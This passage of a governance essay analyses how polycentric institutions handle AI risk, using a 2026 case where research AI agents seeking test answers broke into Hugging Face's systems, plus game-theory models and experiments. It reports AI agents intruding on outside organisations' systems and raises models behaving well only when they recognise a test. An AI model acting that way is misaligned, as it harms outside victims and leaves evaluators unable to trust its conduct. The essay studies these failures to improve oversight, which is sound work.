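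The EU had stronger powers but was less certain that it could use them. By October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about safety, outside evaluations and monitoring. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that some experts therefore thought the Act did not apply to the incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official's reply that the Act applies if a model leaves the test and affects the EU market. At that point the Commission had found no violation and imposed no penalty.

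Both readings are reasonable. Regulating every laboratory experiment as a commercial product would burden researchers who endanger nobody. But an experiment that breaks into another company's computers is no longer a private matter, whatever its developer intended. A clear duty to contain dangerous tests would solve this better than arguing over when a model reaches the market.

### Who could compel a change, and who made one

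Hugging Face could repair its own systems, but it had to ask OpenAI for anything else. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, met OpenAI executives and asked for details of the attack and $100 million worth of compute to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme that supplies more capable security models to defenders. A smaller, less technically skilled victim with fewer admirers in the industry would have had less bargaining power.

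California could not apply its new law, SB 53, to this incident. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, but this one compromised data and computer systems. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considered the omission a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill.

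OpenAI made the main changes itself. It shut down and encrypted the research model most responsible, paused some training and required monitoring for more of its tests. It also set clearer rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI attributed its stricter safeguards partly to the breach and partly to the abilities of its forthcoming model, Astra, so outside pressure explains at most part of the response.

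Other organisations also adjusted. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs, apparently because of the breach, and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Polycentric governance is supposed to encourage this kind of learning. However, Anthropic reviewed its runs and published the findings voluntarily, and another company could have chosen to do neither.

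### A system or a fragmented set

The table gives the response's scores on the eight questions drawn from research on polycentric governance. The answers are about this incident and the institutions that could have acted on it.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do independent centres adjust to one another? | Partly | Anthropic checked its own tests, and OpenAI sought a stronger state law. |
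| Do minimum rules bind everyone? | No | No common rule covered dangerous tests inside companies. |
| Does their authority cover the whole problem? | No | California's law did not apply, and lawyers disputed the EU's reach. |
| Do they measure the same things and share results? | Partly | The companies published detailed findings, but had no common reporting system. |
| Can new bodies form without letting developers escape the rules? | Partly | Independent evaluators gained a role, but developers could still refuse them. |
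| Can affected people identify who is responsible and act? | Partly | Hugging Face learned who was responsible but could only negotiate. |
| Can somebody settle disputes? | No | No forum had clear authority over a dispute between the developer and its victim. |
| Did the damage stay small enough to repair? | Yes | Hugging Face contained the intrusion and kept its public models intact. |

The single "yes" is due in large part to the agents seeking answers to a test and attacking a company with skilled defenders. An agent trying to cause damage, or one that reached a poorly defended hospital, might have led to a different answer under the same rules.

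In McGinnis's terms, the EU's arrangements are at least proto-polycentric, because their separate bodies have defined duties towards one another. The leading American companies also showed some mutual adjustment after the breach. But no general system of rules, which Vincent Ostrom thought essential, connects the companies, California, Washington, Brussels and Beijing. AI governance as a whole is still a fragmented set of institutions in late 2026. These institutions can learn from one another when they choose to, but most cannot make a reluctant developer report a danger or stop a test.

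## When a single failure could be catastrophic

Suppose governments closed these gaps, so that every developer had to report dangers and somebody could always stop a test. There would still be a serious objection to dividing the work among many separate bodies. It runs in four steps:

1. Polycentric systems improve by trial and error.
2. People can learn from an error only if they survive it and can see it.
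3. With some dangers, the least careful participant decides the outcome for everyone.
4. The more independent centres there are, the likelier it is that one of them will be careless.

If all four steps hold for AI, every extra centre adds danger and nobody survives to learn from a failure, so one strict authority looks safer than many loosely connected bodies. The first step is hard to dispute, since Ostrom's communities spent centuries revising their rules. Each of the other three holds for only some dangers.

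### Whose effort counts

In *Why cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by whose effort determines the result. To compare the types, suppose an inspector scores five AI developers out of ten for safety. Four get 9 and the fifth gets 2.

| Type of problem | What determines the result | Result for the five developers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | Everyone's efforts added together | 38 out of 50 | Cutting greenhouse gases |
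| Single best effort | The best effort | 9 out of 10 | Deflecting an asteroid |
| Weakest link | The poorest effort | 2 out of 10 | Eradicating a disease |

If one of the careful developers improves from 9 to 10, the total goes up by one, but the weakest-link result stays at 2. Only the careless developer, or someone able to help or force it to improve, can raise that result.

Problems that need a single best effort are the easiest to solve. *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, published in Resources, gives the example of an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years, which one country would have enough reason to deflect at its own expense. Weakest-link problems, which are solved only if every country succeeds, are harder even when everybody wants the same thing. Some countries could not eliminate smallpox without help, so the rest of the world had to pay for part of their work.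 The benefits of eradication were more than 400 times the cost, yet the campaign struggled to raise the money and nearly failed.

Barrett treats mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they ought not to do, as a separate type. An agreement not to build a certain kind of AI system would be of this type. It has the same weakness as a weakest-link problem if one developer who goes ahead can undo everyone else's restraint.

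Polycentric governance is much better suited to problems where every contribution helps, or where only one attempt has to succeed, than to problems where a single failure could be catastrophic. Each city that cuts its emissions helps a little, and ten research teams are more likely to find a cure than one. Preventing the escape of a dangerous virus is harder to govern this way, because ten careful laboratories cannot make up for an eleventh that lets it out.

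### Five developers over ten years

Small risks add up across developers and years, as they did across the virus laboratories. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance a year of causing a global disaster, independently of the others. If *p* is the yearly risk from each developer, *n* the number of developers and *t* the number of years, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

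If each of five developers independently had a 1% chance of a catastrophic failure each year, the chance of at least one such failure would be 4.9% in one year and 39.5% over ten. With ten developers, it would be 9.6% and 63.4%. The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real figure.

This supports the fourth step of the objection, but the number of companies matters less than it seems. If the five merged and the new company ran the same five projects with the same care, the risk would still be 4.9% a year. A merger would lower the risk only if it ended some of the projects or gave staff more time to be careful, for instance because they no longer had rivals to beat.

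The objection is also much stronger against having many developers than against having many overseers, although both count as "centres". Another company that can start a dangerous project adds to the risk, but another regulator that can only stop one does not, and it may catch what other regulators have missed.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than wise policy.

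His hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, or something equally bad.

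| Kind of vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Who brings about the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A few people who want destruction |
| Type-2a | A state that launches its missiles first can escape retaliation | A powerful state with a reason to strike |
| Type-2b | Global warming is several times worse than it really is | A great many people, each doing slight damage |
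| Type-0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | People who cooperate well but misjudge the risk |

In the first-strike case, one state can cause a catastrophe on its own. In the easy-bomb case, one person could destroy a city, and Bostrom thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would do so. The warming case is an aggregate-effort problem, so Ostrom's argument for acting at every level still applies. The physics experiment weakens the case for a single authority. By definition, the people in charge have all underestimated the danger, so they would go ahead even if they coordinated perfectly. A single world authority would make the same mistake, and a dissenting laboratory might be the only hope of avoiding it.

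Bostrom also describes a case closer to a race between AI companies. Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. Suppose they had instead found a 1% chance and needed ten more years of study to settle the question. Their leaders might still have gone ahead, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Neither side in this scenario wants a disaster, and each would prefer that both wait.

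Bostrom concludes that general protection against a technology that lets almost anyone kill millions would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. Nothing in Ostrom's work is close to that. But Bostrom also suggests narrower measures against particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a DNA synthesis machine. Several governments could share the supervision of these companies, as long as there were still only a few.

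Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be sure it is false. If AI does turn out to give small groups that kind of power, voluntary cooperation among most developers will not be enough.

### Well-meaning mistakes

Well-meaning developers can also cause a disaster. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone but disagree about what that is. If any one of them can act alone, the person most optimistic about an action decides for the whole group. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a grazier, did so, thinking a few would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

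In the mathematical version, a project has a true value *V*, which is negative if the project is harmful. Each of *N* people estimates *V* with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate comes out positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the error, the chance that at least one person carries out a harmful project is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single person then wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

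These figures apply when one person's approval is enough. Under the same assumptions, other approval rules give very different results. The last column is for a useful project with a value of +1.

| Who must approve | Harmful project goes ahead | Useful project fails to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 58% | 0.01% |
| One sole authority | 16% | 16% |
| At least three of five | 3% | 3% |
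| All five | 0.01% | 58% |

A sole authority does much better than five developers who can each act alone. Five bodies that decide by majority do better still, because three of them have to make the same mistake. Separate centres can be safer than one if none can act alone. Under the veto in the last row, however, the most pessimistic member can block a good project. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the mirror image of the curse and cite the veto in the UN Security Council.

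The majority rule works this well only if the errors are independent. Developers who read the same research and need the same revenue may all be too optimistic. A vote limited to those able to carry out a project is also biased, because people who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the means. Someone who considered advanced AI too dangerous to build would probably not have founded an AI company. Including the people who would bear the consequences helps correct this bias and also follows Ostrom's principle of participation.

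Voluntary restraint has worked at least once. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until they met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines. However, they were not competing commercially, and the pause lasted less than a year.

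National law does not fully solve the problem either, because the curse applies to nations as well as individuals. If twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the air, the one most optimistic about the idea will go ahead, even if every country obeys its own law.

Acting alone can also be beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, makes this its main argument. It is a good argument against demanding consensus for every new idea, but it is weaker when a mistake would be permanent. In any case, employees should not need a group's approval before revealing that their company is hiding a danger.

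### Dangers that leave no lessons

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener called the second step of the objection the "tragedy of the uncommons", meaning the misjudgement and mismanagement of rare catastrophes. In a lecture, he observed that societies can overcome an ordinary tragedy of the commons if they learn through experience to act together. Rare catastrophes give people no such experience. CSER, a research centre in Cambridge that studies existential risk, summarised the lecture in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*.

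The public often worries more than experts do about familiar dangers, but Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that it worries less than they do about rare catastrophes. Valencia's water court had support because every farmer could see a dry canal. A regulator asking for money to prevent something that has never happened, by contrast, has to rely on experts' word.

Wiener concludes that the inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty itself, is the best reason for taking precautions in advance. Uncertainty alone would justify caution about almost any new product, but if a faulty toaster burns down a kitchen, its makers can recall the rest. He also warns that precautions against one catastrophe can make another more likely. For example, if careful developers stopped work, a careless one might take the lead.

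A long record without catastrophe can also mislead, because only survivors are around to read it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) study this effect, mainly for natural dangers. Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and *Q* the chance that humanity would have survived it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that survivors will find such a catastrophe in their past is

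*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, survivors would find the event in their history only about 9% of the time, even though it had a 50% chance of happening. If nobody can survive the event, nobody will ever find it in their history, however likely it was.

### Groups that face a shared loss

Laboratory experiments can show, on a small scale, how people behave when a group risks losing everything unless it pays enough to prevent the loss. Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in 2008. Each student in a group of six received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the version, that everyone would lose their remaining money.

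A fair share was €20, which left a student €20 to take home if the group succeeded. With a 90% risk, students in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep only €4 each, yet only five of ten groups reached the target. With a 50% risk, one group in ten succeeded, and with a 10% risk, none did. Failure at 10% was reasonable, since students who paid nothing could expect to keep €36. The failures at 90% are more worrying, because the students knew the danger and could have afforded to avoid it.

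Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told the news agency IPS that the groups that failed could learn to do better if they played again. The communities Ostrom studied improved in this way, but a real catastrophe would rule out another try.

Talking helps here too, as it did in Ostrom's laboratory. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports another game of this kind, in which groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Cooperative players became more willing to carry on after a poor start, but communication did not change the behavior of the real free riders. In an aggregate-effort problem, a group can still succeed if others make up the difference. In a weakest-link problem, others cannot make up the difference because the outcome depends on whoever contributes least.

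Players in these games knew exactly how much they had to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, compared known and unknown danger thresholds. When players knew where the threshold was, collective action to avoid it was "virtually assured", even if they were uncertain how bad the damage would be. Cooperation collapsed when they were uncertain where the threshold was.

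For example, ten countries might have to spend a total of 100 to prevent a disaster that would cost each of them 50. If nine have spent 10 each, the tenth will spend the last 10 to avoid losing 50. If no country expects the others to pay, none will, but a meeting can be enough to get them all to pay.

Now suppose the necessary total could be anything from 50 to 150, with every value equally likely. A country that spends 10 lowers the chance of disaster by at most 10 percentage points, which is worth at most 5 to it, so it is better off spending nothing, whatever the others do. All ten reason the same way and each loses 50, although spending 15 each would have made them safe. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) examines this kind of trap, in which rational players guarantee a catastrophe that all of them want to avoid.

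Better science can change the incentives. In the example, if researchers narrowed the range to 80–120, a country whose nine neighbours had each spent 12 would gain 15 by spending its own 12. Barrett and Dannenberg studied this sensitivity again in a second paper in 2014.

Barrett (2012) says in *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes* that the climate negotiations fit the pattern. Countries can have reasons to pledge less than their own weak target requires, and then to do less than they pledged. AI developers are in a similar position, because nobody knows how capable or badly controlled a system must be before it becomes catastrophic. Governments could still agree on a line, such as a particular result in a safety test. However, a known threshold worked in the experiment because crossing it cost the players money, whereas a developer that crosses an agreed line loses nothing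 unless somebody imposes a penalty.

### A model that favours local enforcement

*A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) presents a model that favours having many local bodies impose the penalty, rather than one global body.

Their model has 100 players who meet in groups of four. Each starts with an endowment and may contribute a tenth of it to protect the group. Unless at least three of the four contribute, everyone in the group risks losing whatever they have left. Some contributors also pay a small tax to fund a body that fines those who do not contribute, and the fine is ten times the tax. A local body needs one taxpayer in a group of four and can fine only members of that group. A global body needs 25 taxpayers among the 100 and can fine anyone. Over time, players tend to copy those who are doing better,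 and occasionally try something at random.

The table shows the average share of groups that got enough contributions.

| Perceived risk of losing everything | One global body | Local bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 50% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

At the higher risk, most groups protect themselves even without penalties, so the type of body hardly matters. At the lower risk, once the global body has 25 taxpayers, its fines drive out the free riders. Contributors who skip the tax then do slightly better than those who pay it, so the others stop paying, the body closes and the free riders return. Contributors to local bodies have the same incentive to skip the tax, but a few groups can keep their bodies going while others lose theirs, and cooperation spreads again from those few.

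Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that a polycentric approach creates better conditions for cooperation than a single global institution does. That is a reasonable lesson for climate policy, though a simulated population of 100 is only weak evidence about governments. The model leaves out the main difficulty of a global catastrophe, because a group that misses its target loses only its own money. If one failed group could ruin the other 24, a success rate of 56.6% would be far too low. The model also doesn't describe a weakest-link problem, since one member in four can contribute nothing without harm. Its global institution depends on voluntary payments, whereas a state can tax people who would prefer not to pay.

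The model is more useful as a warning about how a global body might decay. Governments could fund a strict AI inspectorate after a frightening incident, then lose interest once it had prevented the next few incidents.

### Checks that fail together

Defenders of polycentric governance reply that redundancy can help with safety checks, as in Ostrom's example of the coastal fisheries. Suppose a company, an outside evaluator and a government institute each test the company's model. If each independently misses 10% of dangerous models, only 0.1% get past all three.

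That figure depends on the checks failing independently. If there is also a 2% chance that something makes all three fail at once, the share that gets through rises to about 2.1%, or 21 times as much. A fourth check of the same kind would lower it only to 2.0%, while halving the chance of a shared failure would lower it to 1.1%. Regulators would therefore gain more from an evaluator who uses different methods than from another who uses the same tests.

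In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new bomb would explode with a force of about 6 megatons, and were confident that it would be between 4 and 8. The explosion, known as Castle Bravo, was 15 megatons, and its fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists had assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute. A second team that made the same assumption would have confirmed the wrong answer. AI evaluators could all make a similar mistake if a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test.

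### What near misses can teach

The second step of the objection leaves out errors that fall short of catastrophe. Physicists learned about lithium from the Castle Bravo test without causing a global disaster, and the July 2026 breach led AI companies to examine their own tests. People can also learn without an accident, as the Manhattan Project's scientists did when they calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

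Out of 1,000 dangerous models, the first of the three checks stops 900, the second stops 90 and the third stops 9, which leaves one that gets through. The third check therefore produces nine near misses for every failure. A regulator who hears about these near misses will usually have several chances to act before a dangerous model gets through.

This no longer holds when the checks can share a failure. With the extra 2% chance that they do, about 21 of the 1,000 models get through, but there are still only about nine last-minute catches. In 20 of those 21 cases all the checks fail at once, and the earlier near misses don't show why. Near misses are therefore much better evidence about ordinary carelessness than about a flaw that everybody shares.

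Near misses are also useless if nobody reports them. Pilots and airlines have their own reasons to learn why another plane nearly crashed, but an AI company may fear that admitting to a near miss will drive away customers or bring lawsuits. Ostrom's monitors could see the canal directly, whereas an AI regulator has to rely partly on what companies report. It needs a law that requires companies to report near misses, some protection for those who do, and enough access to notice when a company has kept quiet.

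### Which AI dangers have this form

Most kinds of harm from AI are not weakest-link problems. Biased decisions, fraud and junk contributions to shared software add up case by case, so each company that behaves better reduces the total. Safety research is closer to a best-shot problem, where the result depends on the most successful single effort.

The weakest-link description fits best when a single system could do damage everywhere, for example by helping someone make an engineered virus or by escaping its developer's control. Even then, the outcome depends on how well others can defend themselves, as well as on the least careful developer. In the example of the five developers, if hospitals, power companies and computer networks could contain four out of five failures, the yearly risk of disaster would fall from 4.9% to about 1%. Polycentric governance is well suited to this kind of defence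 because many separate bodies would have to make it work.

However, defences may not keep up. A network that can contain today's AI agents may not contain next year's, and no defence helps much against a virus that spreads before doctors recognise it. Developers can help by giving defenders early access to new systems. Where no defence exists, somebody has to prevent the first failure, and voluntary cooperation among most developers is too weak to do that.

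### The risks of a single authority

Suppose a world authority took over supervision of the five developers and cut each one's yearly risk from 1% to 0.2%. The combined risk would fall from 4.9% to 1.0% a year, and the ten-year risk from 39.5% to 9.5%.

These figures leave out the danger from the authority itself. It might approve a flawed safety method that every developer then had to use, or its leaders might use their control of AI to seize power. The authority is worth having, on this narrow test, only if the yearly chance that it causes an equally bad disaster is below *a*, where

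(1 − *a*) × 0.998⁵ = 0.99⁵

This gives a limit of about 3.9%. Under these assumptions, even a fairly dangerous authority, with a 2% yearly risk of its own, would lower the total ten-year risk to about 26%.

The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If each developer's risk were only 0.3% a year and the authority cut it by the same proportion, the authority could add a risk of no more than about 1.2% before it did more harm than good. People who think AI is very dangerous will therefore tolerate a much riskier authority than people who do not, and much of the disagreement about centralisation comes from this difference. The calculation also compares the authority only with no supervision. Several bodies that could each stop a project, but not start one without the others' consent, might reduce the developers' risk nearly as much and be harder for one person to abuse.

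### Penalties before the harm

Graduated sanctions seem to make little sense when a single breach could cause a global catastrophe, since there may be no court left afterward to impose a fine. Castellón's farmers could tolerate a few hundred water thefts a year because the crops mostly survived them.

Even if a court survived, a penalty after the event would be too small to deter. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can save $500 million by skipping a safety test, and skipping it adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $100 million, which is less than it saves.

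A penalty for skipping the test does not have this problem, because inspectors can impose it even if no harm has happened. If they catch 30% of skipped tests, a $2 billion fine costs the company $600 million on average, which makes the test worthwhile. If they catch 90%, a $600 million fine is enough. Better monitoring allows smaller fines, as it did in Ostrom's irrigation systems.

Penalties should therefore rise with the danger a breach creates, whether or not damage follows. A company that files a report late might get a warning and then a small fine. One that repeatedly hides test results could lose its licence or its access to compute. When a breach could itself be catastrophic, as when a company runs a dangerous system without containment, the regulator would have to stop the system at once and decide on punishment later.

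Emergency orders will sometimes be wrong. In Ostrom's model of two herders, an authority that often punished the innocent left both herders worse off. A mistaken order to pause is easier to forgive than a mistaken fine if the pause lasts a few days and the company can appeal quickly, so a regulator can order one on weaker evidence. An order to delete a model should require much stronger evidence, since nobody can reverse the deletion.

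Severe penalties also give people a reason to hide mistakes. An engineer who expects to lose her job for reporting an escaped agent may try to shut it down quietly, and other companies will never hear what went wrong. A regulator could reduce the penalty for anyone who reports a breach promptly and keep the full penalty for those who conceal one. Japanese villagers went easy on occasional offenders because they would go on living together, whereas a regulator of dangerous AI should be lenient because it needs to hear about failures while they are still small.

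## When a few actors hold most of the power

A regulator can choose to be lenient with a company that reports its failures only if the regulator could also be strict. Most governments could not be strict with the companies that build frontier AI, because these companies are usually foreign, have far more money than any regulator, and know more about their systems than outsiders do. The long-lasting communities Ostrom studied offer little guidance here, because none of them had to cope with large differences in wealth or skill (heterogeneity). Ostrom never claimed to have worked out the effects of such differences.

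### Six kinds of difference

Irrigators may differ in wealth, caste, language, home village, or how much they trust one another. In a chapter of *The Drama of the Commons*, Pranab Bardhan and Jeff Dayton-Johnson point out that these differences often occur together but can each affect cooperation separately. Six kinds of difference matter most for AI.

| Difference in | How it can help | How it can hurt |
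|---|---|---|
| **Wealth** | A rich participant can pay for something that everyone needs | People disagree about what a fair share is |
| **Capability** | The most skilled can do work that others cannot | Nobody else can check that work |
| **Interests** | Participants can trade things they value differently | They may not want the same outcome |
| **Information** | Each participant can supply facts that the others lack | The best informed can hide a danger |
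| **Exposure to harm** | Those most at risk have a reason to lead | Those least at risk have little reason to hold back |
| **Ability to leave** | People can escape a bad arrangement | Those who can leave can demand weaker rules |

A frontier AI developer may have more wealth, capability and information than other actors and also find it easier to leave, while much of the harm from a failure would fall on others. Village studies rarely include this combination.

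### Olson's dominant actor

Olson argued that inequality can sometimes solve a collective-action problem, because a member who gains enough from a collective good will supply it alone. The well that costs 10 to dig brings ten herders 20 in total. If they benefit equally, each gets 2 and nobody digs. If one herder owns 60% of the cattle, he gets 12, so he digs the well and gains 2. His neighbours get the other 8 without contributing, which Olson described as the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

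The same herder also has a reason to hold back. An extra cow would bring him 10 but cause 20 in damage, and he would bear 12 of that, so he doesn't add it. The other nine herders would each bear less than 1 of the damage from adding a cow, so they still overstock. The big herder's restraint saves the pasture only if he can also make them hold back.

He holds back only because he bears most of the damage. If three-quarters of the damage fell on people outside the group, his share would be 3, and he would add the cow. Similarly, a leading AI company may pay for safety research that its rivals can use, because it has the most to lose from a scandal in the industry. It has much less reason to give up a profitable system whose risks fall mainly on outsiders.

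### When differences can be traded

In *Local commons and global interdependence*, Keohane and Ostrom (1995) brought together scholars of local resources and of international relations to study how differences between actors affect cooperation. In one of the papers, *Heterogeneity, Linkage and Commons Problems*, Martin (1994) argued that differences in power and in strength of preference can make states more likely to cooperate if they can credibly link one issue to another.

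Suppose country A would gain 10 from inspecting country B's AI laboratories, and B would lose 4 by allowing it. Country B would gain 10 from fishing in A's waters, and A would lose 4 by allowing that. Neither country would make its concession for nothing, but if they trade concessions, each gains 6 overall. Two countries that wanted exactly the same things could not make this trade.

B might take the fish and then stop the inspections. Martin found that strict rules for ratifying agreements at home help make such links credible. She also found that demand for linkage is higher when an international body needs more than a majority to make decisions, because supporters then have to win over more of the reluctant states.

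Gary Libecap, in the same collection, describes a case where differences in information did more harm. Oil companies that pumped from one underground reservoir could all have earned more by managing it together. But each knew more about its own wells than the others did, and they could not agree on what each company's share was worth.

Ronald Mitchell's study of oil tankers suggests a way to use unequal capabilities. Limits on how much oil ships could discharge at sea worked badly because governments had to catch ships in the act. Rules that required cleaner equipment worked better because insurers, ship inspectors and port authorities could check a tanker before it sailed. An AI regulator could likewise have cloud providers check that a test is properly contained before it starts. This would help only where the provider and the developer are separate companies.

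### Unequal groups in the laboratory

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) added inequality to Milinski's game, in which six students each start with €40 and together must pay €120 over ten rounds. Groups that fell short had a 50% chance of losing everything they had left.

The computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In equal groups, each player paid €2 a round. In unequal groups, three "poor" players paid €4 a round and three "rich" players paid nothing, which left the poor with €28 each and the rich with €40 each. Every group therefore had €36 in its account when the students started making their own choices. In half of the groups, players could twice announce how much they planned to pay, but these announcements were not binding.

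After the unequal start, the poor gain nothing on average from splitting the remaining cost equally. The group still needs €84, or €14 from each player. A rich player who pays that ends with €26, compared with an average of €20 if nobody pays. A poor player ends with an average of €14 either way. But if each rich player pays €20 and each poor player €8, all of them end with €20. The poor are then better off than if nobody had paid, and the rich are no worse off on average.

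The table shows how many groups reached the target.

| | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal start** | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| **Unequal start** | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In the unequal groups that succeeded, rich and poor players paid about €20 each over the whole game, so the rich had made up for paying nothing at the start. In the groups that failed, the rich paid an average of €12.83 and the poor €18.17. Rich players in successful groups also gave more in the first round they controlled, averaging €3.17 compared with €2.06 in failing groups. When the researchers asked whether the rich should contribute more, 90% of the poor players agreed but only 62% of the rich.

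Tavoni and colleagues conclude that the poor will not make up for the inaction of the rich, and that early leadership by the rich matters. But they tested few groups. If inequality had no effect, a gap as wide as five successes to two would still appear about one time in three. Other experiments of this kind have found no clear effect of inequality on success. Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2017) found in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* that the burden may be unfair even when a group succeeds.

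A much larger study, *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026), helps explain why results differ. It tested more than 1,600 people in two types of game. In one, every contribution raised the reward a little, and groups earned most when the richer players' contributions also did more good. In the other, players got a reward only if their contributions reached a threshold, and unequal wealth reduced success regardless of whose contributions did more good.

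In one threshold game, the richer of two players had 36 coins a round, the poorer had 12, and together they had to contribute 24 to earn a reward. The rich player might think 12 each was fair, although that would take everything the poor player had. The poor player might prefer that each give half of what they had, or 18 and 6. Either plan would work, but if each player follows the plan he prefers, the total is only 18 and both miss the reward. Countries could disagree in the same way about how much each should contribute to keeping AI below a dangerous threshold.

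Inequality can also do harm in games without a threshold. Suchon and Théroude (2025) pooled data from 24 such experiments and found that unequal wealth lowered total contributions and that the rich gave a smaller share of what they had.

### A model of rich and poor countries

Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose earlier model favoured local enforcement, published another in 2014 with rich and poor players. A fifth of its 200 players are rich, with 2.5 units each, and the rest are poor, with 0.625 each. The two classes therefore own the same total, and this split roughly imitates the world's countries. Players meet in groups of six, and those who contribute give a tenth of what they have. If a group collects less than 0.3 units, its members risk losing what they have left.

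In a group with one rich player and five poor ones, the rich player and one poor player can reach the target together, because 0.25 and 0.0625 add up to just over 0.3. If the rich player gives nothing, all five poor players have to contribute. A rich free rider therefore does much more damage than a poor one.

Players tend to copy those who are doing better. When they copy across classes, the rich contribute more often and make up for some of what the poor do not give. When players copy only their own class (homophily), cooperation among the poor can collapse and fewer groups succeed. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* (Pacheco and Santos, 2024) later modeled a risk that changes with the success of earlier efforts. In its simulations, risk usually settled at a low level, with developed countries doing much of the cooperating.

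In both models, the rich have reason to cooperate because they would lose the most in a disaster. The leader in AI has less reason to cooperate if it expects to gain enormously from going ahead and thinks the risk is small. The models therefore show whose cooperation matters most, but they do not show that a leading AI power would cooperate.

### How power works inside polycentric systems

An organisation chart may show a dozen independent bodies while one of them makes most of the decisions that matter. Morrison, Adger and colleagues, in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (2019), argue that research on such systems has concentrated on their structure and neglected this problem. They define power as the uneven capacity of different actors to influence the goals, process and outcomes of governance, and divide it into three types:

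- *Power by design* is formal authority, such as the right to make laws, collect taxes or distribute money.
- *Pragmatic power* is the discretion of the people who interpret and carry out the rules every day.
- *Framing power* is the ability to shape how others understand a problem, and so which solutions they will consider.

All three are at work on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. National law protects the reef, under an agreement with the state of Queensland and with support from World Heritage listing. The other two don't show up in the reef's legislation. Officials sympathetic to industry have used their discretion to avoid applying some of the rules. Industry groups, politicians and parts of the media have portrayed regulation as a threat to economic growth, which created public support for repealing related laws on coastal development and land clearing.

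Weaker groups can use discretion too. One international scheme pays developing countries to protect their forests. In some places, local elites have bypassed its safeguards for indigenous people and captured the benefits. Elsewhere, local campaign groups have used it to win indigenous people more secure land rights. Morrison and colleagues therefore object to treating all power as harmful, since a strong body can also steer weaker ones towards a shared goal.

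Their examples illustrate the three types of power but do not measure how often each decides an outcome. The argument still exposes a weakness in the usual case for polycentric governance. A system with many bodies should be harder for one actor to capture, but it can also hide manipulation, because outsiders cannot easily see which body changed a rule or failed to apply it.

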